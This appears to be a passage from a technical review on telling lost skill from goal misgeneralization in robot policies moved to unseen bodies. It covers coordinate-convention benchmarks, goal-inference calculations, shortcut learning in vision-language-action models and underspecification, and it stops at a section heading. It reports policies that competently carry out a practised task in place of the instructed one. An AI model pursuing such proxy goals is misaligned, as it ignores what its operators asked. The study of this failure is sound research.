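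Breaking the score down by task also doesn't reveal whether a policy has lost its skill or its goal. The policy in *SkelWAM* (2026) succeeded in 43.3% of 1,000 zero-shot trials on ten target robots. It managed about 61% on two groups of tasks but only 15% on a group called Cross-Goal and 18% on one called Cross-Long. Because the Cross-Long score was almost as low, the robots may have failed the Cross-Goal tasks because the movements were harder, rather than because they pursued the wrong goals.

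The time limit affects a policy's success rate. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on simulated arms and scenes that were not in its training data. It succeeded in 40.9% of trials within 200 steps and in 63.0% within 500. With the shorter limit, more than a fifth of the trials would have counted as failures only because the arm was slow.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* recommends that researchers also report the causes of failure and sort them into four groups. The system may choose the wrong goal because it misunderstands the instruction or misidentifies the object. Its action format may not match the new robot. The target may be out of the new robot's reach. Or the robot may fail during execution, for instance by letting the object slip. A format mismatch alone can ruin a score, even on a robot that is well represented in the policy's training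 data.

### Skill that is intact but unusable

An engineer writing a file that describes a robot must choose which direction of rotation is positive for each joint, which pose counts as an angle of zero, and in what order to list the parts. Another engineer could choose differently and still describe exactly the same robot. In *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GaugeBench to measure what happens to a policy when only these choices change.

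Take a joint with angle q, speed q̇ and turning force τ. In the rewritten coordinates, these become

q′ = σ(q − q₀),  q̇′ = σq̇,  τ′ = στ

where σ is +1 or −1 and q₀ is the pose that the new file calls zero. The rewriting can also change the order of the joints. The policy receives its readings in the new coordinates, and the simulator interprets its commands in the new coordinates too, so the machine itself behaves as before. To confirm this, Malladi and colleagues simulated every rewritten robot for 100 steps alongside the original. They accepted the rewrite only if the two agreed to within 10⁻⁷ on each physical quantity, after allowing for the change of coordinates.

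Three MetaMorph policies learned to run on flat ground with 100 UNIMAL creatures. Their average return was 4,030.6 on 80 of these familiar bodies and 1,489.6 on 98 unseen bodies. When the files describing the 80 familiar bodies were rewritten, the average fell to 51.6, a larger drop than on the unseen bodies.

The policies kept what they had learned. When Malladi and colleagues converted the inputs back to the original coordinates and the commands to match, the policies, with unchanged weights, reproduced their original returns exactly in all 2,400 combinations of policy, body and rewrite. Updating only the averages and spreads that the policy uses to scale its inputs raised the return from 51.6 to just 60.0.

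Changing one convention at a time showed which of them mattered:

| Change to the files of familiar robots | Average return | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse some joint axes | 146.6 | 3.6% |
| Move the joint-angle zeros | 3,939.2 | 97.7% |
| Reorder links and joints | 1,445.9 | 35.8% |
| All three | 78.0 | 1.9% |

The last row differs from the earlier 51.6 because this comparison used a different set of rewrites. In the axis test, each joint had an even chance of being reversed. When a joint is reversed, a reading that meant "bent forward" now means "bent back", and commands push the joint the opposite way. Moving the zero shifts the angle readings by up to half a radian but doesn't change the direction of any command.

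Reversing an axis changes the joint readings and commands, but also the fixed description of the body that MetaMorph receives, so Malladi and colleagues tested each change separately. The policies kept 2.5% of their performance when only the readings and commands changed. Changing only the description left them with 37.6%, roughly what they kept on unseen bodies. Changing the readings and commands was therefore enough to cause the collapse.

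The same thing happened to ModuMorph, whose return fell from 4,336.5 to 54.1, and to an unrelated family of modular policies in another simulator. Those policies travelled an average of 1.356 metres in the commanded direction on familiar designs and 1.143 metres on new ones. Axis reversal reduced the average on familiar designs to 0.014 metres.

Training can remove much of this weakness. Malladi and colleagues trained three more MetaMorph policies, reversing randomly selected joint axes in about half of the training episodes. These policies kept 80.6% of their performance under axis reversal, up from 3.6%, but performance on the original files dropped by about 10%, from 4,030.6 to 3,606.3. The training helped less when the other two conventions also changed, and the policies then kept 30.9% of their performance. It made almost no difference on unseen bodies, where the return was 1,491.2.

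GaugeBench shows that a policy can have a skill and be unable to use it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if, with some tuning, it can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. By that standard, the MetaMorph policies could still run, since they needed no tuning. They also fell far short of the intended goal. But to count a case as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the policy do some other non-trivial task almost as well as possible, and GaugeBench did not identify such a task.

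In a simpler experiment with a similar result, Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Turning the view back would presumably have restored its behaviour. They still classify this as a capability failure, because what the agent did served no apparent goal.

Scrambled joint directions can explain even the GaugeBench scores that are low enough to look deliberate. Depending on the policy, between 9 and 16 of the 80 robots with rewritten files did worse than they would have done by applying no force. In the second simulator, the robot moved against the commanded direction in 157 of 360 cases. Malladi and colleagues describe some of the MetaMorph gaits as actively counterproductive. A robot whose joints push in scrambled directions will drift somewhere, sometimes backwards, so these results are no evidence of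 another goal. A robot that kept going backwards from many starting positions and corrected its course after a push would be evidence of one.

Malladi and colleagues do not estimate how often real robot files differ in these ways. Their exact repair also needs both versions of the file, and an engineer with a new robot usually has only one. The engineer would have to check that the new file follows the training conventions before drawing conclusions from a low score.

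### Does the behaviour look aimed at anything?

One way to look for a goal is to compare how well a goal and a fixed set of reactions explain the robot's movements. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*, and Langosco and colleagues based their statistical definition of goal misgeneralization on it.

Orseau and colleagues considered paths through a small grid that contained four balloons. A "device" chooses each move by a rule based on what is directly ahead and which way it last moved. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both explanations allow for mistakes. Each gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the rules or goals it covers. If M_agent and M_device are these probabilities, and both explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

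P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

A path that went straight to a balloon had a negative log probability of 11.31 under the agent explanation and 18.16 under the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely. For a path that went round in circles, the figures were 37.48 and 18.01, which strongly favours the device explanation. The device explanation was also more likely for a random path, with a probability of 0.92, although neither explanation fitted that path well.

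The method can also detect a goal when the movement is clumsy. It classified one path as an agent's even though the path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. This is useful for robots because a policy on a new arm may move unsteadily while heading for the wrong object.

Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation to paths that imitate different kinds of failure. They imagined a policy that had learned to reach a fixed square in a 20-by-20 grid. If the goal moved and the path still led to the old square, the probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999. If the path wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674. A path to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so an agent-like path is evidence of a wrong goal only when the intended reward is low. The calculation also gives a probability for each candidate goal, which helps identify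 the proxy goal.

Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths themselves, so they have shown that the test can separate clear-cut cases in a grid, but not that it works for a trained policy on an unseen body. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. With a new robot arm, an experimenter also has to know what competent movement looks like on that arm to work out how an agent would use it to fetch the cup, and perhaps nobody knows that yet. If only a cup and a bowl are on the bench, a rougher version of the test would compare the hand's path with a direct reach for each object.

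### Recording what the robot did

Experimenters who already suspect a particular proxy can score the policy on that proxy as well as on the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their minimax-regret experiments. In the earlier example of the longest limb, a creature that follows a backward-pointing limb will score badly on forward distance but well on distance in the limb's direction. A creature that has lost its gait will score badly on both.

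Scoring a proxy works best alongside a check on bodies or scenes where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour. A policy that does well there has kept its skill, whichever goal it follows. However, this method can only detect a proxy that someone has thought of, so a creature that runs competently in a direction matching neither goal would look as if it had lost its skill.

Recording the executed goal of each trial, meaning what the robot actually achieved, can help observers tell a lost skill from a lost goal. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), researchers asked robot policies for a different visible object without changing the scene. All the policies mostly picked up the original object, which a success rate would have recorded only as failures.

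Other papers separate finding the right object from finishing the task. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the score for following the instruction was 83.1% over 295 trials, while full success was 72.9%, so in some of the failures the robot had already reached the right object. *APT* (2026) sorts failures into language errors and physical execution errors. All 20 trials of π0.5, a widely used VLA, failed through language errors, such as starting the wrong subtask. The paper's own policy succeeded in 13 trials, failed in six through language errors and failed in one through an execution error. These tests measure how well a policy follows instructions, not how an unseen body affects it.

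*Cloak* (2026) comes closer, because it scores unseen hands and grippers in stages. In a pick-and-place task, the first stage is reaching the correct object. But the robot fails this stage whether it reaches for the wrong object or for nothing, so the observer still has to note where the hand went.

Even a record of which object the robot grasped can mislead. In *LAP* (2026), one of the comparison policies often overshot a tissue on an unseen arm and grasped the tissue box instead. An observer who recorded only that the robot took the box might have suspected a wrong goal, but poor aim was the more likely cause.

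Differences in strategy alone should also not change the label. In an example from Ai and colleagues, a robot too slow to shake a garment open unfolds it step by step.

### Could the new body have done it?

A failed trial may only mean that the new body could not have succeeded, as with the short arm and the cup at the back of the bench. When Fan and colleagues generated robot arms at random, 84.4% of the designs collided with themselves and 97.5% of the rest could not perform a set of typical grasps, which left about four designs in a thousand. They then kept only trials that a motion planner had completed with the same arm, so the 37% of trials that their policy failed were possible for those arms, though perhaps difficult.

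Other studies handle this in simpler ways. *PointPilot* (2026) marks the tasks a given robot cannot do and leaves them out of the average. *CaPtain* (2026) records the first thing that blocked each failed zero-shot trial, with the robot's reach as one of the categories.

Another option is to train a specialist policy on the new body. Success proves that the body can do the task, but the specialist may fail only because the training went badly. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained specialists for seven simulated humanoid robots that had to stand up after a fall. Policies trained on six of the robots and tested on the seventh succeeded in 72% of trials when the seventh was Wolfgang, but in only 17% to 42% when it was any of the others. Most of the specialists learned the task, which suggests that their robots were physically able to do it. The specialist for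 NUGUS, the tallest robot, did not learn to get up reliably, but a policy trained on NUGUS together with other robots succeeded in 81% of trials on it.

### A two-by-two test

One experiment can combine most of these checks. Suppose that in training the red cup was usually at the right end of the bench and the blue bowl at the left, so "fetch what is on the right" was a good proxy for "fetch the red cup". The experimenters test the old arm and a new arm, each in two layouts, always with the instruction to fetch the red cup. The position cue agrees with the intended goal in the usual layout, but conflicts with it in the second, where the two objects are swapped.

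They run 100 trials in each of the four cells and record whether the arm delivered the cup, the bowl or nothing. The table gives invented counts, in that order, for four possible results.

| Invented result | Old arm, cue agrees | Old arm, cue conflicts | New arm, cue agrees | New arm, cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | 95 / 1 / 4 | 92 / 3 / 5 | 50 / 3 / 47 | 48 / 5 / 47 |
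| Wrong goal on the new arm only | 95 / 1 / 4 | 92 / 3 / 5 | 88 / 2 / 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| Wrong goal on both arms | 95 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 88 / 4 | 88 / 2 / 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| Some lost skill and some wrong goals | 95 / 1 / 4 | 92 / 3 / 5 | 70 / 5 / 25 | 28 / 47 / 25 |

The new arm's overall success rate is 49% in every row, so readers of a study that reported only this figure could not tell the four results apart.

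When the position cue agrees with the instruction, a policy can succeed by following either one, so a fall in success from the old arm to the new one measures lost skill. This fall is 45 points in the first row and 7 in the second. The effect of the goal is measured by the success rate when the cue agrees minus the success rate when it conflicts. In the capability-failure row, this difference is 3 points on the old arm and 2 on the new one. The new arm often delivers nothing, but it rarely delivers the bowl. The pattern of goal misgeneralization appears where only the new arm has the wrong goal. There the difference rises from 3 points on the old arm to 78 on the new one, and in nearly all of the additional failures the arm delivers the bowl instead of the cup.

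Testing the old arm as well shows whether the new body is responsible for the wrong goal. When the policy has the wrong goal on both arms, conflict lowers its score by 87 points on the old arm and 78 on the new one. The policy was already following position on the old arm, but an experimenter who tested only the new arm would have blamed the new body.

The design works poorly if the new arm rarely succeeds even when the cue agrees. If it succeeds in only 5 of 100 such trials, conflict can lower the success rate by at most 5 points, so the success rates provide almost no evidence about the goal. MetaMorph with rewritten files is close to this. Another weakness is that the new arm may find the left-hand end of the bench harder to reach. The experimenters can check this by putting the cup there with nothing else on the bench. If the arm fetches the cup, reach is not the problem, but if it goes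 to the empty right-hand end instead, it is probably following position.

Poor aim could also look like a wrong goal. An arm that always veers to the right might deliver the cup in one layout and the bowl in the other, just as a policy that follows position would. Testing with the objects in many different places would help to tell the two apart, because a veering arm should miss by a similar distance wherever the objects are, while a policy that follows position should land accurately on whichever object is further right.

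A coordinate mismatch, like those in GaugeBench, could produce another pattern. If the new arm's software reversed left and right, the arm might go for the bowl in both layouts. A policy that follows position would deliver the cup whenever the cue agrees, so if the arm often went for the bowl in that layout, this would suggest an interface fault or a proxy other than position.

No published experiment appears to fill all four cells with an unseen body and record the executed goals. The closest is in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* by Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), who used two simulated two-armed robots, Aloha and Franka, and gave each three tasks that the other never demonstrated. Aloha's tasks included pressing a stapler, and Franka's included turning a switch. They trained one policy on all the demonstrations and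 tested each robot on its own tasks and on the other robot's. A scripted expert first confirmed that every test scene was solvable.

In training, each robot had its own set of tasks, so its body was a perfect cue to which set it would face. Swapping the tasks between robots made that cue misleading. A policy that predicted joint commands directly succeeded in 53.7% of trials on each robot's own tasks and 24.0% on the other robot's. The best version predicted a shared code for movements, which a separate decoder turned into commands for each robot. It succeeded in 69.3% of trials on the robots' own tasks and 61.3% on the swapped ones. Adding wrist cameras raised success on the robots' own tasks to 71.3% but cut it to 46.0% on the swapped ones. Alvarez and colleagues say this is consistent with a policy that relies on how each robot looks, though it does not establish the cause.

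Both robots had appeared in training, so this tested unseen pairs of robot and task. It also measured only success, which leaves the cause of a failure unclear. A Franka that didn't press the stapler may have tried and failed, or it may have started one of the tasks it was trained on, if the scene contained the objects for it.

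## Do robot policies trained on several bodies carry out the wrong task?

Yes, they do, at least on types of robot included in their training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" to three policies trained on the pooled Open X-Embodiment data. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge, one of the pooled datasets. The Coke can task occurs only in RT-1, a dataset that another laboratory recorded with a different robot.

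### Which robot picked up the can?

The test took place in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic copies of the Bridge and RT-1 settings. The paper's text does not name the robot. According to the leaderboard site Wizwand, SIMPLER's standard tasks have a WidowX arm put the spoon on the towel and the Google Robot pick up the can. The can had to be in the scene for the robot to pick it up, so Xing and colleagues probably gave the spoon instruction to the Google Robot in the can's usual scene. Both robots had appeared in training, so neither would have been an unseen body.

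If that was the arrangement, everything except the instruction had been paired with the Coke can task in training, including the robot, the background, the camera angle and the can itself. The policies may have recognised the robot, but they could equally well have recognised the table. If the experimenters had instead put a can in the WidowX's scene, the body would have been the one paired with the spoon task in training, and reliance on the body couldn't explain the result. Body, scene and task are confounded in this test, so it doesn't show which cue misled the policies.

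The text also doesn't say whether a spoon and a towel were within reach. If they weren't, no policy could have followed the instruction. The trials would then show that the instruction had little influence, but they wouldn't meet Shah and colleagues' condition for concluding that the policies had a wrong goal.

Xing and colleagues also found that only 165 of the pool's 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset, and that only 3.7% of the possible pairs of datasets had any task in common. They counted each instruction as a task, so they missed overlap between similar jobs with different wording. The opening images of the different datasets formed mostly separate clusters, so a single image is often enough to identify its dataset. However, two datasets can use the same type of arm, so tasks may be less closely linked to bodies than to datasets.

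### How much a body can reveal about its task

Xing and colleagues use normalized mutual information to measure how closely a task and an irrelevant factor vary together in training. For a task u and an irrelevant factor v, it is

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) )

The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about the task in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces that uncertainty. The result ranges from 0, when the factor gives no information about the task, to 1, when each determines the other.

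Suppose the training data consist of two equally large datasets with no task and no value of v in common, and that u and v vary independently within each dataset. Then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), with C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

where the subscripts number the datasets. Observing v identifies the dataset, which settles a choice between two equally likely options, so I(u, v) is 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the task is the average uncertainty within a dataset plus one bit for which dataset it is, and the same holds for v. Putting these values into the definition gives the formula.

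Xing and colleagues mention the type of robot arm as one of the factors that affect an observation, but they do not work out the formula for it. Let v be the body, with one body per dataset, so that H(v₁) and H(v₂) are both 0. If a white arm fetches cups and plates equally often, and a black arm fetches bowls and jugs equally often, H(u₁) and H(u₂) are both 1. C is then 2, and Ī is 4/6, or 2/3.

If the black arm fetches plates instead of jugs, there are three tasks and the datasets overlap, so the formula no longer applies and Ī has to be calculated directly. Plates make up half of the data and cups and bowls a quarter each, so H(u) is 1.5 bits, and H(v) is 1 bit. Cups and bowls identify the arm that fetched them, while plates give no information about it, so I(u, v) is 0.5 bits. Ī is therefore 2 × 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.4.

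The same calculation works for other hypothetical mixtures:

| Training data for two arms | Ī between task and body |
|---|---|
| One task each, none shared | 1 |
| Two tasks each, none shared | 0.67 |
| Two tasks each, one of them shared | 0.40 |
| Both arms do the same two tasks, but each does its own usual task 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Both arms do the same two tasks equally often | 0 |

Having every robot do every task a few times is therefore not enough to break the link. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on Ī for overlapping datasets, which falls to 0 when the datasets share all their values. But their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both datasets. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera and both record cups and bowls. One uses the left camera 90% of the time and, independently, fetches cups 90% of the time. The other does the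 same with the right camera and bowls. The bound is 0, but Ī is actually about 0.32.

The measure describes how much of a shortcut the data offer, but a policy may not take it. When each arm has two tasks, the body alone doesn't determine the task, so the policy still needs the instruction, but only to choose between that arm's two tasks. If the white arm is then told to fetch a jug, the policy might carry out whichever of that arm's tasks the instruction most resembles.

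### The same test with a camera in place of a body

In their controlled experiments, Xing and colleagues varied the camera's viewpoint and kept the robot the same. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Panda arm handles household objects, and chose tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction changes to match. In training, one group of starting positions always appeared from one range of viewpoints, and the other group from another. In the test, they swapped the ranges.

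Evaluators watched a video of every trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly carried out the task associated with the viewpoint, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even unsuccessfully, and 0.5 if the behavior was unclear. The average score is called the "degree of shortcut learning". An arm that fumbles the right object still scores 0, so the measure separates a wrong goal from poor execution much better than a success rate does. The middle score is less informative because it covers both an arm that aims between two objects and one that hesitates.

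Widening each range of viewpoints, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three policies tested rely less on the shortcut. One of these was π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets, so pretraining did not prevent the problem. As the data became more varied, the policies first stopped following the viewpoint and only later began to succeed at the instructed task.

The real-robot experiment used a Piper arm, two cameras and two bags on a table. π0 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of each task. The instruction to put the tissue bag on the plate always came with images from the left camera, and the instruction for the snack bag with images from the right. After fine-tuning, π0 often reached for the bag that had been paired with the camera in use. The table gives the results for swapped cameras, with 10 trials per condition.

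| Data for fine-tuning π0 | Degree of shortcut learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object's task, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the third object, the arm attempted the right task in every trial, so the remaining 25% were failures of execution. The extra demonstrations never paired either bag's instruction with the other camera, so the policy evidently learned from the third object that the camera doesn't determine the task. If half of each camera's data came from the third object's task, Ī between task and camera fell from 1 to 0.4, as in the example of the shared plates. One task that two robots both perform might weaken the link between body and task in the same way, though changing the body also changes the movements the task requires.

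More variety can also make generalization worse. In one LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. Success on the swapped pairings fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small VLA. The formula accounts for this, since Ī rises from 0.46 with five equally common tasks per viewpoint to 1 with a separate viewpoint for every task. By the same reasoning, adding ten robots to a training set could strengthen the shortcut if each does only one task.

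Xing and colleagues used SIMPLER again to test π0, after fine-tuning it on 116 successful trials from the RT-1 setting and 126 from the Bridge setting. With conflicting instructions, the degree of shortcut learning was 1.0, meaning that the policy clearly took the shortcut in every trial. Editing the training images so that objects from one setting also appeared in the other reduced the shortcut but did not remove it. The two settings normally use different robots, so the body may again have contributed, as may any other difference between the settings. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which features policies exploit in the full Open X-Embodiment data.

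### When the scene outweighs the instruction

Tests from 2026 show how often a VLA can succeed without its instruction. The policies had trained on the types of robot used in the tests, so the results apply to unseen bodies only by analogy.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. On LIBERO, it scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on the three task groups in which each scene has only one task. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, it scored 9.8%, about what it would get by choosing a task at random, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

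A policy trained with instructions might still rely on them. To test this, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took VLAs trained on LIBERO and removed the instruction at test time. They then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that use LIBERO's scenes but have instructions for a different task that is possible in the same scene. For each trial, they recorded whether the robot completed the instructed task and whether it completed the one it had practised in that scene. All figures are percentages of trials.

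| Policy | LIBERO success with instruction | LIBERO success without instruction | LIBERO-CF: instructed task done | LIBERO-CF: practised task done | LIBERO-CF: neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 21.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 | 25.9 |

The last column is 100 minus the two columns before it. OpenVLA-OFT skilfully completed a task other than the one requested in more than three-quarters of the trials, so its 0.4% success rate alone understates its ability to carry out tasks.

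Some LIBERO-CF tasks involve objects that were not in the policies' fine-tuning data, so some failures could be due to a lack of skill. Fang and colleagues tested this on one group of tasks by removing the object that the practised task required while keeping the instructions the same. The three policies' average success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. So in many of the earlier failures, the policy did the practised task even though it could have done the instructed one. But 60% of trials still failed after the competing object was removed, and a familiar target can't explain those failures.

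Policies trained on the same data can rely on visual shortcuts to very different degrees. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found this in VLAs trained on one dataset but built on different vision-language models.

### When the instruction outweighs the scene

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials after changes to the instruction or the positions of objects in LIBERO. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of trials and performed another task from its training in 15%. Including a few trials that mixed the two, familiar behaviour made up 69%. The policy followed the changed requirement, at least roughly, in 27%, and its movement broke down in only 4%. Some changes were mild enough for the familiar movement to remain valid, and without those the share of familiar behaviour was 87%. A second VLA, GR00T-N1.7, showed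 familiar behaviour in 73% of the 381 tests.

The scene alone cannot explain the 15%. The new instruction affected the policy, but it triggered a practised task that did not match the request.

Chen and colleagues also separated the choice of target from the movement towards it. When they shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often went to the old place and took whatever now stood there. In nine trials they swapped the objects and then shifted the one that had taken the target's place. In all nine, the arm adjusted its path and went for the shifted object, which was the wrong one. A blind replay of a memorised movement would have missed, so the policy was clearly using its cameras. An observer might think the policy understood the task because the arm corrected its course.

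Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that policies can make the same mistake for opposite reasons. They recorded where the gripper first closed for six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks. When the requested object was swapped with another, five of the six closed the gripper almost only at the requested object's old location. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

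In these trials, either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place, because both were associated with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location from the scene's original task. With the other three, π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5, the instruction overrode the camera images, and the arm went to where the requested object had stood when it was the target in training, even though the object was now elsewhere.

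A lack of skill doesn't fully explain π0.5's errors. The instruction can influence the policy's action directly or through the image, where it helps locate the named object. By a stricter count than before, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, and blocking the route through the image lowered it to 0. The weights stayed the same, so the policy could already find some of the objects it normally missed. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes because the object was in its usual place. The policy still reached it in 199 of 200 trials.

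A single word can also trigger a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a coffee-making task that combined colours and positions in new ways but required only movements seen in training. In one type of failure, the arm moved down in response to the word "red", regardless of where the red object was. In another, the arm took the top object whatever the instruction was.

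These differences could matter on a new robot, because a new body changes the images but not the words. A policy that relies on the scene might lose its cue, while one that retrieves a location from the words might keep reaching for the same place. This is a guess based on results from a single arm, but a test on two bodies could check it.

### Wrong tasks and lost skills

A policy that relies on a shortcut can carry out the wrong task or suffer a capability failure, depending on what happens to the cue. In LIBERO-CF, the cue remained but conflicted with the instruction, and the policies often completed the practised task. Lian and colleagues instead removed the cue. They trained a VLA without instructions on real recordings from Bridge and RT-1, where its action-prediction error was 0.13, close to the 0.08 of a version with instructions. In the visually different scenes of SIMPLER, its success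 rate was close to zero. This looks like a collapse of skill, but the policy could have been moving coherently towards something else, which a success rate would not show.

A new robot may therefore mislead a policy most when it closely resembles a familiar one, as the short black arm resembles the bowl-fetching arm in the earlier example. A robot unlike any in the training data lacks this misleading resemblance, and the policy may simply fail on it.

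A robot arm can seem to reach for something on purpose without having a stable goal. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (2025) tested a policy that had seen the target at two positions in training. The arm reached for one of the two at random, without using its cameras to find the object, so it never succeeded more than half the time, even when the object was at one of those positions. Chen and colleagues' nine trials are a stronger case of a wrong goal, because the arm kept adjusting until it reached a particular object.

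Trials in which the robot completed neither task are harder to classify. They made up at least 45% of π0's trials in LIBERO-CF. Some were probably failed attempts at the practised task, since the gripper touched that task's object in 63.0% of trials but π0 completed the task in only 45.0%. In others, the robot may have stalled. Counting all the failures as goal misgeneralization would overstate the problem, but counting only completed wrong tasks would leave out failed attempts at them.

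### Changing only the robot

The published tests that come closest to changing only the robot mostly report success, and not which task the robot carried out.

*PointPilot* compares two policies on three simulated robots, using matched random seeds. The X-VLA policy grabbed a roller in 100% of trials on the ALOHA robot, which it had trained on, but in only 79% on the ARX arm and 21% on the Piper arm, which it had not. PointPilot's own policy, which predicts how the object should move and leaves the arm's movements to a separate controller, succeeded in 98%, 85% and 79% of trials on the same robots. The success rates are not enough to tell what X-VLA did in its failed Piper trials. If the roller was the only object on the table, X-VLA could not have chosen the wrong one.

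*Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) replaced a UR5 arm with a Fanuc arm that was absent from pretraining. The proposed policy kept a high success rate, while policies with other action formats failed completely before further training. The experiment also moved the robot's base and rotated the coordinates of its hand. The failures could therefore come from mismatched coordinates, as in the GaugeBench experiments, so they aren't evidence that the policies pursued a different goal.

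*EmbodiSteer* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a policy can keep its goal when it is moved to a robot arm. People demonstrated each task with a handheld gripper, so the training data for the real-world tests contained no robot arm. One policy per task then controlled both a UR5 and a Panda. In simulated trials, the basic policy often failed because the hand or another part of the arm hit an obstacle, even though the hand was moving towards the right object. However, each policy in the real-world tests was trained on only one task, so the robots had no other practised task to carry out instead.

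Two other papers come close to testing this. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) moved five tasks from the Piper arm to the Piper-X, a robot with the same cameras and the same number of joint readings. The policy had already been trained on the Piper-X with other tasks, so only the pairing of task and body was new. The report scores progress through each task, which doesn't show whether the policy carried out a different one. *π0.7* (2026) measured how well a policy followed instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and separately whether it could transfer tasks to another robot. In one transfer, a single large arm had to bag a shirt after the policy had learned the task from a smaller two-armed robot. This required a different strategy, which would have made it harder to judge from the movement alone which task the policy was carrying out.

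*Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) comes closest to testing a change of body alone. It placed a KUKA arm in LIBERO, where the arm succeeded in 70 of 80 trials with its wrist at full strength. With the wrist at 25% strength, it succeeded in 29 of 80 from the same starting states, so the change of arm alone did not explain the loss. But these were ordinary LIBERO tasks, and in most LIBERO scenes the instructed task is the one the policy practised, so a policy that followed the scene and ignored the instructions could have done just as well. Giving both the KUKA and the original Panda the conflicting instructions from LIBERO-CF would show whether the policy follows the instructions or the scene, provided that the experimenters recorded which task each arm carried out.

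## When training fits several goals, what decides which one is learned?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Those scores then give little reason to prefer one model over another. In CoinRun, an agent that gets the coin and an agent that goes right were two such models.

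When several models score equally well in training, which one is learned may depend on the random seed, how engineers encode the inputs, what the policy learned earlier, or how often training includes situations in which the goals require different actions. The seed is a number that fixes the network's starting weights and often the training examples or their order. Researchers have studied these influences on goals mainly in small mazes, where the agent made the same four moves in training and testing. None of the maze experiments changed the agent's body, so applying their results to robots not seen in training relies on analogy.

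D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended behaviour. If a shortcut earns a higher training score than the intended solution, every training run should learn the shortcut. If the two tie, runs that differ only in their seed may learn different solutions. They found such differences in models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. If a robot fetches a bowl instead of a cup, retraining it with new seeds can therefore help show why. If some of the new policies fetch the cup and others the bowl, the data probably did not determine which object to fetch. If all of them fetch the bowl, the data may favour it, but the two solutions may also tie, with fetching the bowl being easier for the network to learn.

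Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave the right answer for every training string, and so did checking for proper nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on similar strings. On strings with equal counts but improper nesting, most networks followed one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

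A third, smaller group of networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. That rule would have misclassified half of the negative training examples, so these networks could not have been using it in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of learning, and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar strings. If something similar happens in robot policies, a list of proxy goals that fit the training data could still miss the goal a policy pursues on a new body.

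### Colour, shape and the green channel

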